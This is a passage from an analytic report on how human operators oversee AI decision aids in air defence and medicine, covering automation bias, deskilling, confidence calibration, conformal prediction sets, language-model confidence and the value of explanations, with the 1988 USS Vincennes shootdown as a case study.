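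The participants in the drone experiments had a similar excuse. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant on four or five of the twelve trials, so six disagreements were only weak evidence that the robot in the experiment was guessing.

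So the objection holds against many claims that people are irrational, but it does not help an organisation that counts the operator as a safeguard. If the operator's sensible policy is to follow the program every time, the officer learns nothing new from her approval. That policy is also sensible only where the program is more accurate than she is.

### What the program does not flag

When a program misses a hostile aircraft, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look, whereas she can at least inspect a wrong label. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The experimenters deliberately included many AI errors, so the result shows that an absent prompt can mislead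 people but not how often this happens in clinics.

The earlier example with 10,000 tracks shows why an operator might neglect tracks the program doesn't flag. It leaves 9,320 tracks unflagged, of which ten are hostile, or one in 932. If she examined all 9,320 as accurately as she did the flagged ones, she would find eight hostile aircraft and wrongly suspect 931 others. Ignoring unflagged tracks saves her a lot of work, and she will rarely regret it. But if she isn't looking for the ten hostile aircraft among them, the unit needs another sensor or person to look for them.

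People are more likely to make omissions when an aid has long been reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy increases the bias. However, the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy, so predictability may be the cause, because users who don't see an aid's accuracy drop are not reminded to check it and can turn their attention to other work.

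An operator can check an accurate program less often without being complacent, because a program that fails once in 1,000 tracks needs fewer checks than one that fails once in ten. Kahn and colleagues therefore judge whether an operator monitors enough by how accurate the technology is and how important the task is. But an operator who stops checking also stops finding errors, so her opinion of the program will tend to improve even if the program has not become more accurate.

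### Rejecting good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite similar evidence that people distrust a normally highly reliable system more after it fails. One proposed explanation is that people expect a machine to repeat its mistakes but a colleague to learn from them.

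Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since the error is evidence of how reliable the program is. But a mistake near an airport is no reason to doubt how the program performs over open sea.

Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported a descent. They may have misread the display without distrusting it, so it is doubtful that this was algorithm aversion.

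Medicine offers a clearer example of people gaining little from a machine that performs well alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on six complex written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed its correct suggestions or asked it the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which.

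People seem warier of machine advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decision-making in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, people's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. The drone participants were also deciding whether to kill, but the robot advised them on which symbol they had seen, and they readily deferred to it.

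Over-reliance and under-reliance could both come from the same habit. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) reports that people combine a machine's judgement with their own by simple averaging. Someone who did this with every machine would give a poor one too much weight and an excellent one too little.

### Students, cadets and trained crews

Mistakes made by undergraduates and online volunteers may not be a good guide to those of experienced air defence operators. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for operators when the identification task is simple. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each image. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong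 at random, and could change their answer.

The two researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using quiz questions, experience with AI products and general familiarity. They estimate that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. In their view, novices distrust AI, people who know a little about it trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

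The data support only part of this account. Changing an answer could make it better or worse, so the 16% may reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, so they may have been guessing and had nothing to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing, but the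 description made little difference to the public.

The comparison can't establish whether military education explains the difference. The cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely known. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right during practice compared with the public's 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

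The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45%, is probably misleading because it appears to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers count anyone who did not switch to the right answer as rejecting the advice, and their totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. Taken at face value, the figure would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance.

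Skill at the task may protect people from wrong advice better than knowledge of AI does. In both radiology experiments, the most experienced readers were the least affected, whereas in the West Point comparison, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose AI suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

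The experiments with lay people are therefore probably a better guide to the kinds of error that crews will make than to how often they will make them. A trained crew also works under procedures, which can lead it to rely too much on the machine. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An operator's own judgement offers little protection if her unit has taught her to defer. Dratsch suggests that automation bias decreases when users feel accountable for their decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023), but holding them accountable is only fair if they have the time and information to disagree.

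### Losing the skill to check

An operator can catch the program's errors only if she could identify the track without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens this ability. Designers of industrial plants automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic controls and take over when those failed. But without use, she loses her manual skills and the working knowledge she needs to notice when a reading looks wrong. She also tends to take over when something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant by hand every day.

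Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisors of early automated plants had often spent years controlling them manually, and that their successors would not have this experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. The same loss of experience could happen in air defence when the last operators who learned to identify aircraft from raw radar data retire.

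Sánchez found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill after doctors had used AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist.

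Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors were keeping the AI for patients who probably had adenomas, which would have lowered the rate in procedures without it. But it does not make the patients before and after the change comparable. No centre in the comparison went without AI, so a different mix of patients, the season or some other change over those months could explain the fall.

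Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in attention, which might recover faster than a lost skill, but the study did not test this.

The possible loss of skill also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that could guarantee AI for every procedure might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill. But an air defence unit can't guarantee that its program will work, because an enemy will try to jam the radar or deceive the software, and the operators will then have to identify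 tracks themselves. Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Regular practice with the program switched off is the obvious thing to try, and air defence crews could do it on recorded tracks without risking any aircraft.

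## Showing how confident the machine is

An operator with forty tracks on her screen can't examine them all, so she needs some sign of which of the machine's labels to check. Many systems provide this by showing a confidence figure with each label, such as "hostile, 87%". The figure helps only if it is accurate and she has a better option than following the machine when it is low.

### What the number should mean

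In a calibrated system, about nine in ten labels marked 90% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers group the outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose the identification program marks 100 tracks 90% and is right on 70 of them, then marks another 100 tracks 60% and is right on 60. Its error is

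(100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

An engineer could remove this error by relabelling the first hundred tracks "70%". But the operator would then see 70% on half the tracks and 60% on the other half, which would hardly help her find the wrong answers. Separating right answers from wrong ones is a different ability, called discrimination. A common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The relabelling leaves this program's AUC at about 0.55.

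A calibration error of zero can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the earlier program, which is right 98% of the time over open sea and 70% near an airport, gives a confidence of 90% for 500 tracks over open sea and 200 near the airport. It is right on exactly 90% of the 700 tracks, so its calibration error is zero, but an operator stationed near the airport sees a figure that is 20 points too high.

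The displayed confidence also depends on the share of hostile tracks in the data used to calibrate it. If engineers calibrated the display on test tracks, half of which were hostile, it would still show 95% for a flagged track on an ordinary day with mostly civilian traffic, when the correct figure in the earlier example is 28%.

Calibration is hard to check for rare cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found no errors in 42 cases of one skin cancer, but this was not enough to certify an error rate below 5% after correcting for testing several claims at once. Even without that correction, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 42 cases. That chance drops below 5% only with 59 cases. An air defence unit may not have recordings of 59 hostile tracks of a given type.

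### A percentage beside the label

A confidence percentage lets the operator rank tracks and compare each one with a firing threshold. It doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty, which might be a weak radar return or a track that fits two kinds of aircraft equally well. It also doesn't show how many past cases support the figure.

Many classifiers give each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. However, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated scores by default. Displaying the raw score as a percentage is therefore risky.

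Even an informative confidence percentage may not improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing confidence helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability on each case, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. People also found the AI's low-confidence cases harder, so they had little to contribute when the display showed low confidence.

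Suppose the program shows high confidence on 70% of tracks and is right on 99% of them. It is right on 69% of the rest, which makes it right on 90% overall. If the operator is right on 80% of tracks in both groups, she should take over whenever confidence is low, which raises the pair's accuracy to about 93%. But if she also finds the low-confidence tracks difficult and is right on only 60% of them, taking over lowers the pair's accuracy to about 87%, and she would do better to follow the program throughout. Before fitting a confidence display, it would be worth testing operators on the tracks where the program does badly.

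Showing people inaccurate confidence percentages does measurable harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed.

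| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

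In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was over- or underconfident, gave them feedback after each practice case, and showed them its overall record. About three quarters now recognised the fault. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This help seems to have made them trust the AI's answers less, as well as its percentages, although the answers were as good as before. Because participants received all three kinds of help together, the experiment can't show which one had this effect. It still suggests that engineers should correct the percentage before displaying it, rather than leave operators to adjust for it.

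The machine's percentage also affects how sure people feel about their own answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in a decision moved much closer to the AI's confidence when they had its advice, especially if they followed it. So if the operator tells the officer that she is 90% sure, she may be repeating the program's figure, and an officer who has already heard that figure could count it twice.

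### Alarm levels and words

A graded alarm sorts tracks into a few levels, usually by colour. In the earlier example, the program flagged 680 of 10,000 tracks, of which 190 were hostile. Suppose engineers split these flags into red and amber, with a threshold for red that 76% of hostile tracks and 0.5% of harmless ones exceed:

| Level | Tracks | Hostile tracks | Chance that a track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
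| Red | 201 | 152 | 76% |
| Amber | 479 | 38 | 8% |
| None | 9,320 | 10 | 0.1% |

The colours are quick to read, but the operator can't see where a track lies within its level. Two nearly identical tracks get different colours if they fall on either side of the threshold, and a borderline red track looks the same as an unmistakable one. Because 92% of amber tracks are harmless, she might also learn to ignore amber and miss the 38 that are hostile.

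In a drone surveillance experiment, coloured markers showed the AI's classifications but not its confidence in them. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a study with a co-author from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had 17 people identify objects on the ground in virtual reality. A marker over each object was red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if it did not. With a fast AI, participants were right 87.1% of the time when the marker was right and 50.2% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. With a slower and more accurate AI, the figures were 90.3% and 61.1%. The researchers had told participants that the AI was imperfect, but not which markers were doubtful. An amber marker for uncertain classifications might have helped, though the experiment did not include one.

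Stating confidence in words is useful when the decision-maker hears a spoken report and never sees the screen, but two people can mean different things by "likely". The UK Probability Yardstick, a scale for intelligence assessments, assigns a range of probabilities to each of a short list of phrases. A decision-maker who knows the scale can then interpret "highly likely" the same way regardless of who wrote it.

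Replacing a probability with a word such as "likely" loses some information. Suppose a scale uses "likely" for anything from 55% to 75%. An officer who should fire above 60% can't tell from "likely hostile" whether the track passes her threshold. If her threshold is 95%, the phrase is precise enough, because the whole range lies below it. She also can't tell whether "likely" describes the program's score or the operator's view after checking it, unless the reporting format requires the operator to say which.

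People do seem to understand the order of such phrases. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' estimates of the chance that the answer was right rose with each step. However, this doesn't show that people would assign each phrase its intended range of probabilities, as a scale like the Yardstick requires.

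### A set of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, such as "airliner or fighter", and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Cresswell and colleagues describe the standard method, which works with any classifier that scores each possible label. For a 90% guarantee on 99 recorded tracks, it goes as follows:

1. For each recorded track, take the score the program gave to the true label and subtract it from one. A high result means the program did badly on that track.
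2. Put the 99 results in order and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new track, include every label whose score, subtracted from one, is no higher than 0.85. In other words, include every label that scores at least 0.15.

If the program scores a new track 0.50 for airliner, 0.30 for fighter, 0.12 for drone and 0.08 for missile, the operator sees "airliner or fighter". If it scores another track 0.92 for airliner, she sees only "airliner". The number of labels therefore shows how uncertain the program is. The method doesn't depend on how the program works, but it does require new tracks to come from the same mix as the recorded ones.

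The guarantee covers only the average over all tracks. If 98% of tracks are harmless, the sets could leave out "hostile" for every hostile aircraft and still contain the correct label 98% of the time. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for hostile tracks, but only if they have enough recordings of such tracks.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few cases, because the best-known form of the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. For example, nine recorded tracks are enough for a formal 90% guarantee if the largest of the nine results is used as the threshold. But the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine tracks that engineers might have recorded. About 13% of those sets would give a threshold so low that the true rate is under 80%, and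 the engineers could not tell whether theirs was one of them.

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets with 450 people, each given one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Participants had no help, the AI's three most likely answers, or a conformal set that contained the correct answer about as often as the three answers did. The conformal sets led to higher accuracy than the three answers on all three tasks. On emotions, people scored 59.1% with the conformal sets and 55.4% with the three answers. The conformal sets were also shorter on average, and people did best when a set contained a single label.

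This supports varying the length of the list, but it doesn't show that a set is better than a percentage, because no group was shown a percentage. On two of the three tasks, people with conformal sets were right less often than the AI's single best answer. For emotions, that answer was right 67.2% of the time.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did compare sets with percentages. They asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 categories. Some saw the AI's best answer with its score, some saw its ten best answers with their scores, some saw a conformal set without scores, and some had no help. Most of the photographs had added blur, snow or frost. On the easier of these, people were right 89.6% of the time with one scored answer, 85.7% with ten, and 79.5% with a conformal set. The order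 changed on the harder ones:

| Display | Hard images with shorter sets (about 30 labels) | Hard images with longer sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Best answer with its score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten best answers with their scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

On the hard images with longer sets, people did about as well without any help as with a list of 91 labels. The sets still contained the right answer for nine in ten of the hard images, while the ten best answers contained it for six in ten of one group and two in ten of the other. That advantage might not last in use, because the conformal guarantee doesn't cover images altered in this way, and another kind of damage could have made the sets much worse. Over the whole experiment, accuracy was 63% to 66% with the three displays and 41% without help.

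*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A set of "airliner or fighter" doesn't show how likely each is, so an officer can't compare it with her threshold for firing. A unit could adopt a simple rule, such as holding fire whenever the set includes an airliner. But even if the sets included "harmless" for 95% of harmless tracks, they would omit it for 490 of the 9,800 in the earlier example. Sets seem better suited to helping an operator decide what to rule out next than to helping an officer decide whether to shoot.

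### Confidence from language models

A radar classifier produces a score for each label, but a language model, such as one that summarises intelligence reports, produces text. Engineers can estimate the language model's confidence in three ways.

The first is to use the probabilities the model calculates as it generates text. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of "true". These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, but the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. Companies often don't give customers access to these probabilities. *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also cites evidence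 that training models on human feedback can distort them.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation required. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is correct if the model has learned something false, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

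The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or event. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as one and a wrong answer as zero. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875.

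Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The worst score was 0.367, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was among Google's newest models in the test. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

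The same two leading models did very badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 34.4% and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scale AI calculates the error from the model's stated confidence, as a root mean square, so it is not comparable with a Brier score. But a model with Gemini's accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have an error of only 54%. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Even so, good calibration on one set of questions clearly does not guarantee good calibration on another, so a defence ministry would need to test a model on the kind of question its analysts ask.

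The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. Prompts designed to elicit better confidence figures, including a scale on which 95 to 100 meant "absolutely certain", substantially improved calibration for every model tested. A unit that edits its prompt may therefore change what "90%" means without changing the model.

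Users often see no figure for the model's confidence and judge it from the prose, which is a poor guide. Steyvers and colleagues showed people the models' ordinary explanations and asked them to estimate whether each answer was right. These estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the model's explanations but kept its answers the same. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

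Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the responses whose wording fitted the model's confidence, such as low-confidence answers that came with "I am not sure". People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. The participants knew little about the subjects, and in the multiple-choice experiments they usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the radar operator who finds the same tracks difficult as the machine does, they gained little from an accurate warning because they had no better answer of their own. An analyst who can consult another source or postpone the decision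 has more to gain from it.

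## Showing the reasons for a recommendation

The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, crew members wrongly reported to him that the airliner was descending.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes. The recorded altitude rose steadily from take-off and had reached 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The recorded speed was about 380 knots. Several crew members remembered an aircraft at 7,000 to 8,000 feet, and one remembered it descending at 445 knots. The investigators matched one man's figure of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds after the hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

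The crew also believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct machine identification to reject, contrary to the account by Kahn and colleagues. The mistake began when the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code on a separate readout. He had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the readout kept querying transponders near the airport after the airliner had flown on. A military aircraft on the ground there may well have answered. The military code appeared only once or twice, while the airliner's transponder kept sending a type of code that civil aircraft use. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens, and the label did not show how little evidence supported it.

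Those four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small readout at each console, in a list of about ten items. The investigators' description of the readout mentions no symbol for climbing or descending, so an operator would have had to compare successive readings to tell which the aircraft was doing. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and left the readouts to his operators.

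The display explains only part of the error. The sailor who reported the descent had a readout that showed the altitude rising. The officer who passed his report to the captain did not check his own readout. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the sailor was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigators also thought he might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself.

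Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive. Crowe still wanted the Navy to look into marking tracks as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the displays would change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. An altitude marker would have let the captain see for himself that the plane was climbing, but to doubt the F-14 label, he would also have needed to know the reason for it.

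### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model in 2014 for deciding what a display should reveal about the software behind it. They based it on situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Their situation-awareness-based transparency model has three matching levels. For a radar track, the display might show:

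1. What the system is doing: "Tracking object 12. Classed as hostile. Engagement recommended."
2. Why: "No transponder reply. Outside civil airways. Descending."
3. What it expects, and how uncertain that is: "Within range of the battery in 60 seconds. 76% likely to be hostile. Altitude uncertain by 500 feet."

In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a National Academies expert committee, reports that adding the agent's reasons to the first level increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the third level increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Participants did not report a higher workload.

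So the reasons helped people recognise both good and bad advice, while the third level mainly helped them recognise bad advice. Recognising bad advice matters more when the operator is there as a safeguard. However, the third level in the model includes both predictions and uncertainty, and these figures do not separate their effects.

Other experiments also generally show that transparency helps. In a 2022 review of 15 studies, Wickens and colleagues found that it reduced the problems people have when automation has left them out of the loop. The evidence on its drawbacks is more mixed. Most of the experiments that the National Academies committee cites found no increase in perceived workload, but one found that showing uncertainty did increase it. In an older experiment, how confidence was displayed significantly changed how long people took to decide. Too much information sometimes made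 matters worse, depending on the operator's personality. The committee also found that the information displayed varied widely between studies, which makes it hard to tell which items are worth displaying.

The committee distinguishes this kind of real-time display from explanations, which look back at how a system reached its output. It thinks operators under time pressure will mostly rely on the display, and explanations will mainly help them understand the system better next time. Others argue that operators in combat will be too busy even for the display, so they need to use training, briefings and debriefings to learn how the system behaves. The *Vincennes* case supports a compromise. The ship's officers might have had time to notice an upward arrow, but not to read a paragraph about transponder queries. If they had learned in training that the readout could pick up an aircraft at the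 airport, they would have had a reason to doubt the code.

### Kinds of explanation

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) separates three tasks that designers often treat as one. AI researchers work out what drives a model's output, data scientists turn the result into text or pictures, and interface designers fit these to the user's job. An explanation can go wrong at any stage, and how it does so depends partly on its form.

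Feature highlights mark the inputs that contributed most to an output. They might appear as a coloured patch over a suspect area on a scan, or as a bar for each measurement of a radar track. SHAP, a common method, averages how much each feature changes the score over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the program gives a track a hostility score of 10 if it is neither descending nor silent, 40 if it is only descending, 20 if it is only silent, and 90 if it is both. Descent adds 30 points if it is added first and 70 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 50. Silence adds 10 or 50, so its share is 30.

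These shares add up to the rise from 10 to 90. But an operator who sees "silence: 30" could easily conclude that silence always adds 30 points, when it adds only 10 for an aircraft in level flight. The charts are also hard to read. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a study in which even data scientists struggled with tools of this kind. Kornowicz added written descriptions to his own charts after people in a pretest did not understand them.

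A display can instead show similar past cases, such as the five recorded tracks most like the new one, with what each turned out to be. This suits people who usually reason from experience, and they can inspect the cases themselves. But the result depends on which cases are in the library. Suppose half the recordings are of hostile aircraft, and four of the five nearest matches are hostile. Because the library is evenly split, those matches give a likelihood ratio of only 4. If 2% of live tracks are hostile, the chance that the new one is hostile is then about 8%. The program may also measure similarity by features that an experienced operator would ignore.

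Written rationales are the easiest to read. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could produce them by listing the rules that had led to the answer, although users often got more detail than they wanted. A neural network has no such list, so its designer needs another way to produce the rationale. In Kornowicz's experiment, a simple statistical model made the estimates, and a separate language model, GPT-4o, turned the SHAP values into sentences. If GPT-4o had made a mistake, the user would have read a fluent explanation that misstated how the estimate was made.

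Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model then uses that text as input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But the answer also depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training, and the written steps may leave out something that mattered.

### When a plausible reason is not the cause

Suppose engineers trained the identification program on recordings in which nearly all the hostile tracks came from one type of radar. The program may have learned to recognise that radar's update rate. It now labels an airliner hostile because the same type of radar is tracking it, and a language model adds the explanation "descending and outside civil airways". Both statements are true, and an expert might well have given the same reasons. The operator confirms both and approves the label. Her check was accurate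 but could not have found the fault, because neither fact affected the label.

Engineers can test for this by changing one input at a time. They could replay the track with a level flight path and see whether the label changes. If it stays "hostile", the descent was not necessary for the label, though it could still have been one of several sufficient reasons. They could then change the update rate. For written reasoning, they could alter one step and see whether the answer changes, or put a misleading hint in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer follows it. These tests take time and many cases, so they should be done in the laboratory, and an operator can't run them during an engagement.

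People's stated reasons, like a machine's, may not be the ones that led to their decision. After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the captain listed more than a dozen facts he remembered considering, and two senior officers still disagreed about whether the report that the aircraft was descending had been decisive. Most people know that a colleague may be rationalising, but they may not expect it of a machine, particularly if its explanation looks like a record of what it did.

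The National Academies committee cites two studies from 2019 in which people relied more on automation after receiving explanations that contained no meaningful new information. So if users like an explanation, or say that it increases their trust, that is poor evidence that it helps them judge the advice.

### Explanations and over-reliance

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve joint decisions when people and an AI are about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's recommendations than without them, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern across several studies, in which explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when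 the AI was wrong.

This can improve average accuracy while weakening the person as a safeguard. In the earlier example of difficult tracks, the program and the operator disagree on 26 of every 100, and the program is right on 18 of those. Suppose the operator would normally keep her own view, but a persuasive explanation changes her mind in half the disagreements, regardless of who is right. She gains nine correct answers and loses four, so her accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But she now catches only four of the program's ten errors instead of eight.

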